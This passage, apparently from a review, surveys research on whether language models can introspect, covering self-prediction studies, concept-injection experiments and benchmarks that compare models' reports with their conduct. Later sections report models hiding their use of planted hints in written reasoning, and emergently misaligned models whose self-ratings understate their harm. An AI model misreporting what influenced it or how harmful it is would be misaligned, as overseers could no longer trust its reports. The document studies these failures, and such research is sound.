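| Llama, properties of short replies | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o, properties of short replies | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |
| Llama, whether hints or follow-up questions sway its answer | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

On short replies, each model predicted its own answers better than the other model predicted them, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More training examples wouldn't have closed the gap either, since GPT-4o stopped getting noticeably better at predicting Llama after about 10,000 examples. But GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points, and before training even GPT-4o did little better than always guessing the most common answer.

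The last row shows that a model's accurate predictions about itself are not always evidence of special access. Llama's most accurate predictions were about whether a question such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer, but GPT-4o predicted this slightly better.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. This also changed GPT-4o's replies to other prompts. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

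They suggest that the models simulate their own replies. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", a model might compute "Fuji" in its middle layers and extract the second letter, "u", in later ones. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. A single forward pass can't simulate a whole review. A model could use simulation to predict its answer, but not to judge whether the answer is right.

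### The near-twin problem

Llama may predict Llama's behavior better than GPT-4o does only because the two models are very different. A model more similar to Llama might do just as well. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this using 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in their random starting point.

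They measured each model's preference between two sentences, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", in two ways:

direct preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

stated preference = log P("1") − log P("2"), after a question about which sentence is better

The stated preference is averaged over both orders of the sentences. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

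The more similar two models were, the better one's stated preferences predicted the other's direct preferences, but a model's stated preferences predicted its own direct preferences no better than similarity alone would explain. Even within one model, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, so one accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in the other. A second experiment tested which of two words models preferred as the continuation of a text. It gave the same result, including for nonsense text with no correct answer.

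All the models chose the grammatical sentence more often than chance, so they weren't simply confused by the questions. As in the multiplication example, they showed accuracy without special access. The weak correlation also fits the finding that stated confidence is not a simple readout of token probabilities.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and asked about the next few words, while Song and colleagues gave no training and asked about grammar and word choice. Neither study trained a nearly identical model to predict the original model's behaviour, which would be the most informative comparison. If the second model did equally well, it could judge the original's answers as well as the original could. The experiment with Claude's replies doesn't rule this out, because changing a model's weights also changes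 any simulation it runs.

### Injected concepts

An outsider can read the same prompt as the model, which makes it hard to show that the model used anything else. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic got around this by changing the activations and leaving the prompt alone. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares the method to neurosurgery. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes the procedure:

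1. Record the activations just before the model replies to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The result is a vector for the concept of bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add the vector at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. In control trials, add nothing.
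4. Count a success only if the reply is coherent, reports an injected thought, and names the right concept, and if the report comes before the model has mentioned the concept.

The last requirement excludes cases where the model could have inferred the injection from its own text. In one such case, the model denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and only then reported an injected thought.

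Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials under the best conditions and gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. Injection worked best at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. With injections in later layers, the model tended to mention the concept without first reporting that it had detected anything. The model missed most weak injections, while strong ones produced garbled text or replies dominated by the concept. Injecting the same vectors before unrelated questions whose answer was "no" did not produce more "yes" answers, so the vectors don't seem to make the model more agreeable in general.

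Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to self-evaluation. Lindsey inserted a random word such as "bread" into the model's turn, then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting the vector after the word did not have this effect. The model's judgement therefore depends partly on earlier activations, which someone reading the conversation can't see. However, the model is still judging whether the word was likely, not who wrote it, because pasted text produces the same activations as identical text the model wrote itself.

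### How detection works

Other researchers repeated the injections in open models, where they could also study the mechanism. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B, which detected 39% of them at the best setting, again with no false alarms.

The ability to detect injections came from later training. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose training stages are all public, learning to imitate example replies did not raise the detection rate above the false alarm rate, but the direct preference optimisation that followed did.

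Macar and colleagues traced Gemma's detection of injected disturbances to two groups of units in its multilayer perceptrons. "Gates" in later layers push the model towards answering "No" by default. "Evidence carriers" in earlier layers respond to different kinds of disturbance and suppress the gates. Resetting the gates to their normal level during an injection lowered the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%.

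The default "No" seems to hide some of what the network registers. With a weaker injection, removing the activation direction that produces refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, though false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) found a similar effect in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Concepts were injected only into the earlier part of a conversation, so the model could detect them only through results stored from that part. Its answers denied the injections, although its activations contained clear signs of them. When the prompt included an accurate explanation of how such introspection could work, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points.

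A low rate of self-report is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information. The same may be true of stated confidence, since probes often find more information about correctness in the activations than the model expresses. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns that Claude can report when asked, and says Claude's other patterns are less reportable. A model might have access to some of its internal states but not to the ones that best predict its errors.

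### Noticing that something is wrong

A model can notice an injection without knowing what the injected concept is. Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected up to 54% of injections but correctly named at most 14%. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, which was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

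If the models could identify the injected concept, even their wrong guesses should be related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect only that something is unusual. The models may name the concept correctly because the injection itself makes them more likely to talk about it. Correct naming fell sharply when Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, which supports this explanation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their model's answers contained information about which of nine concepts they had injected, but Lederman and Mahowald object that the injection could have made the right word more likely there too.

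Their controls also weaken the evidence for detection. At one of the better settings, Qwen said that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. At the better settings, it still reported its own injections more often than it made any of these false claims, so it does seem to detect some of them. The 0% false-alarm rate for Qwen comes from only 30 control trials, so the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

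Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that injection requires access to internal states. They argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires the model to represent something about those states, for example that someone has altered them. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers got too large, and it would often be right without monitoring itself in that sense.

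Some trials tested what the models were responding to by using the prompt, rather than a change to the activations, to push the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when explicitly instructed to tell prompting and injection apart. This suggests that the models detect unusual states whatever the cause.

They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input did as well as the models, so an outsider could have made the same predictions. When the labels were unrelated to the text's meaning, the models were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

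How much these objections matter depends partly on how introspection is defined. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a lighter definition that gives privileged access less importance. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated the injection experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". He concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection in open models, and that researchers with access to the leading commercial models need to show that theirs are different.

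Whether a model represents its states in Singh and colleagues' sense matters little for self-scoring. A general detector of unusual states would still be useful if wrong answers tended to produce such states, though it would miss errors the model has firmly learned.

### Reports of conduct

Users more often need to know what a model will do than what is in its activations. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) therefore compares models' statements about their behaviour with their actual behaviour. Its benchmark has nine tasks, including predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the answer and estimating how likely an answer is to be right.

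In one test, adding a short misleading statement to a school maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted, in a separate conversation beforehand, that the addition wouldn't change their answer. Models also often fail to report such influences afterwards. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models used hints planted in the prompt, but mentioned using them in their written reasoning in only a minority of cases.

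A model whose answers rarely change can score well by always predicting "no change", so Zeng and colleagues measure skill as

skill = score of the model's predictions − score of a simple rule

where the rule uses only overall frequencies, such as always predicting the most common outcome. Current models had some skill but were far from perfect, and more capable models weren't always better. On predicting whether an answer would change, some small and mid-sized models showed more skill than several of the strongest.

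Three families of open models became better overall at answering questions about their own behaviour after reinforcement learning on such questions, and some of the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training. Tests across models suggested that the gains did not consistently come from privileged access. A model can learn that misleading statements often change its answers without observing how they do so, and that knowledge would be just as useful for scoring its own outputs.

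Models can also describe their general character. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) reports an experiment on three sizes of GPT-4.1. The models were first fine-tuned on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. They were then fine-tuned again on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, the models rated themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful, without seeing examples of their behaviour. The table gives average scores from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

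| Stage | Trivia: measured harm | Trivia: self-rating | Code: measured harm | Code: self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After realignment | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings tracked the models' behaviour, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across 15 versions. But the experiment did not compare them with ratings from another model, which might have given similar ratings if it knew about the fine-tuning or had read a few of the replies. The self-ratings also may not be reports in the usual sense, because a model that has learned to give bad answers to all sorts of questions might call itself evil simply because that is another bad answer.

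The trivia models also show that a self-rating can improve faster than the behaviour it describes. After realignment, the largest model's measured harm had fallen to 0.18, while the two smaller ones still averaged about 0.55. Yet the average self-rating for all three was 0.14. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since measured harm counts only the worst of ten replies to each prompt, while a self-rating could describe typical behaviour. Even so, anyone who relied on the self-ratings would have judged the smaller models much safer than they were.
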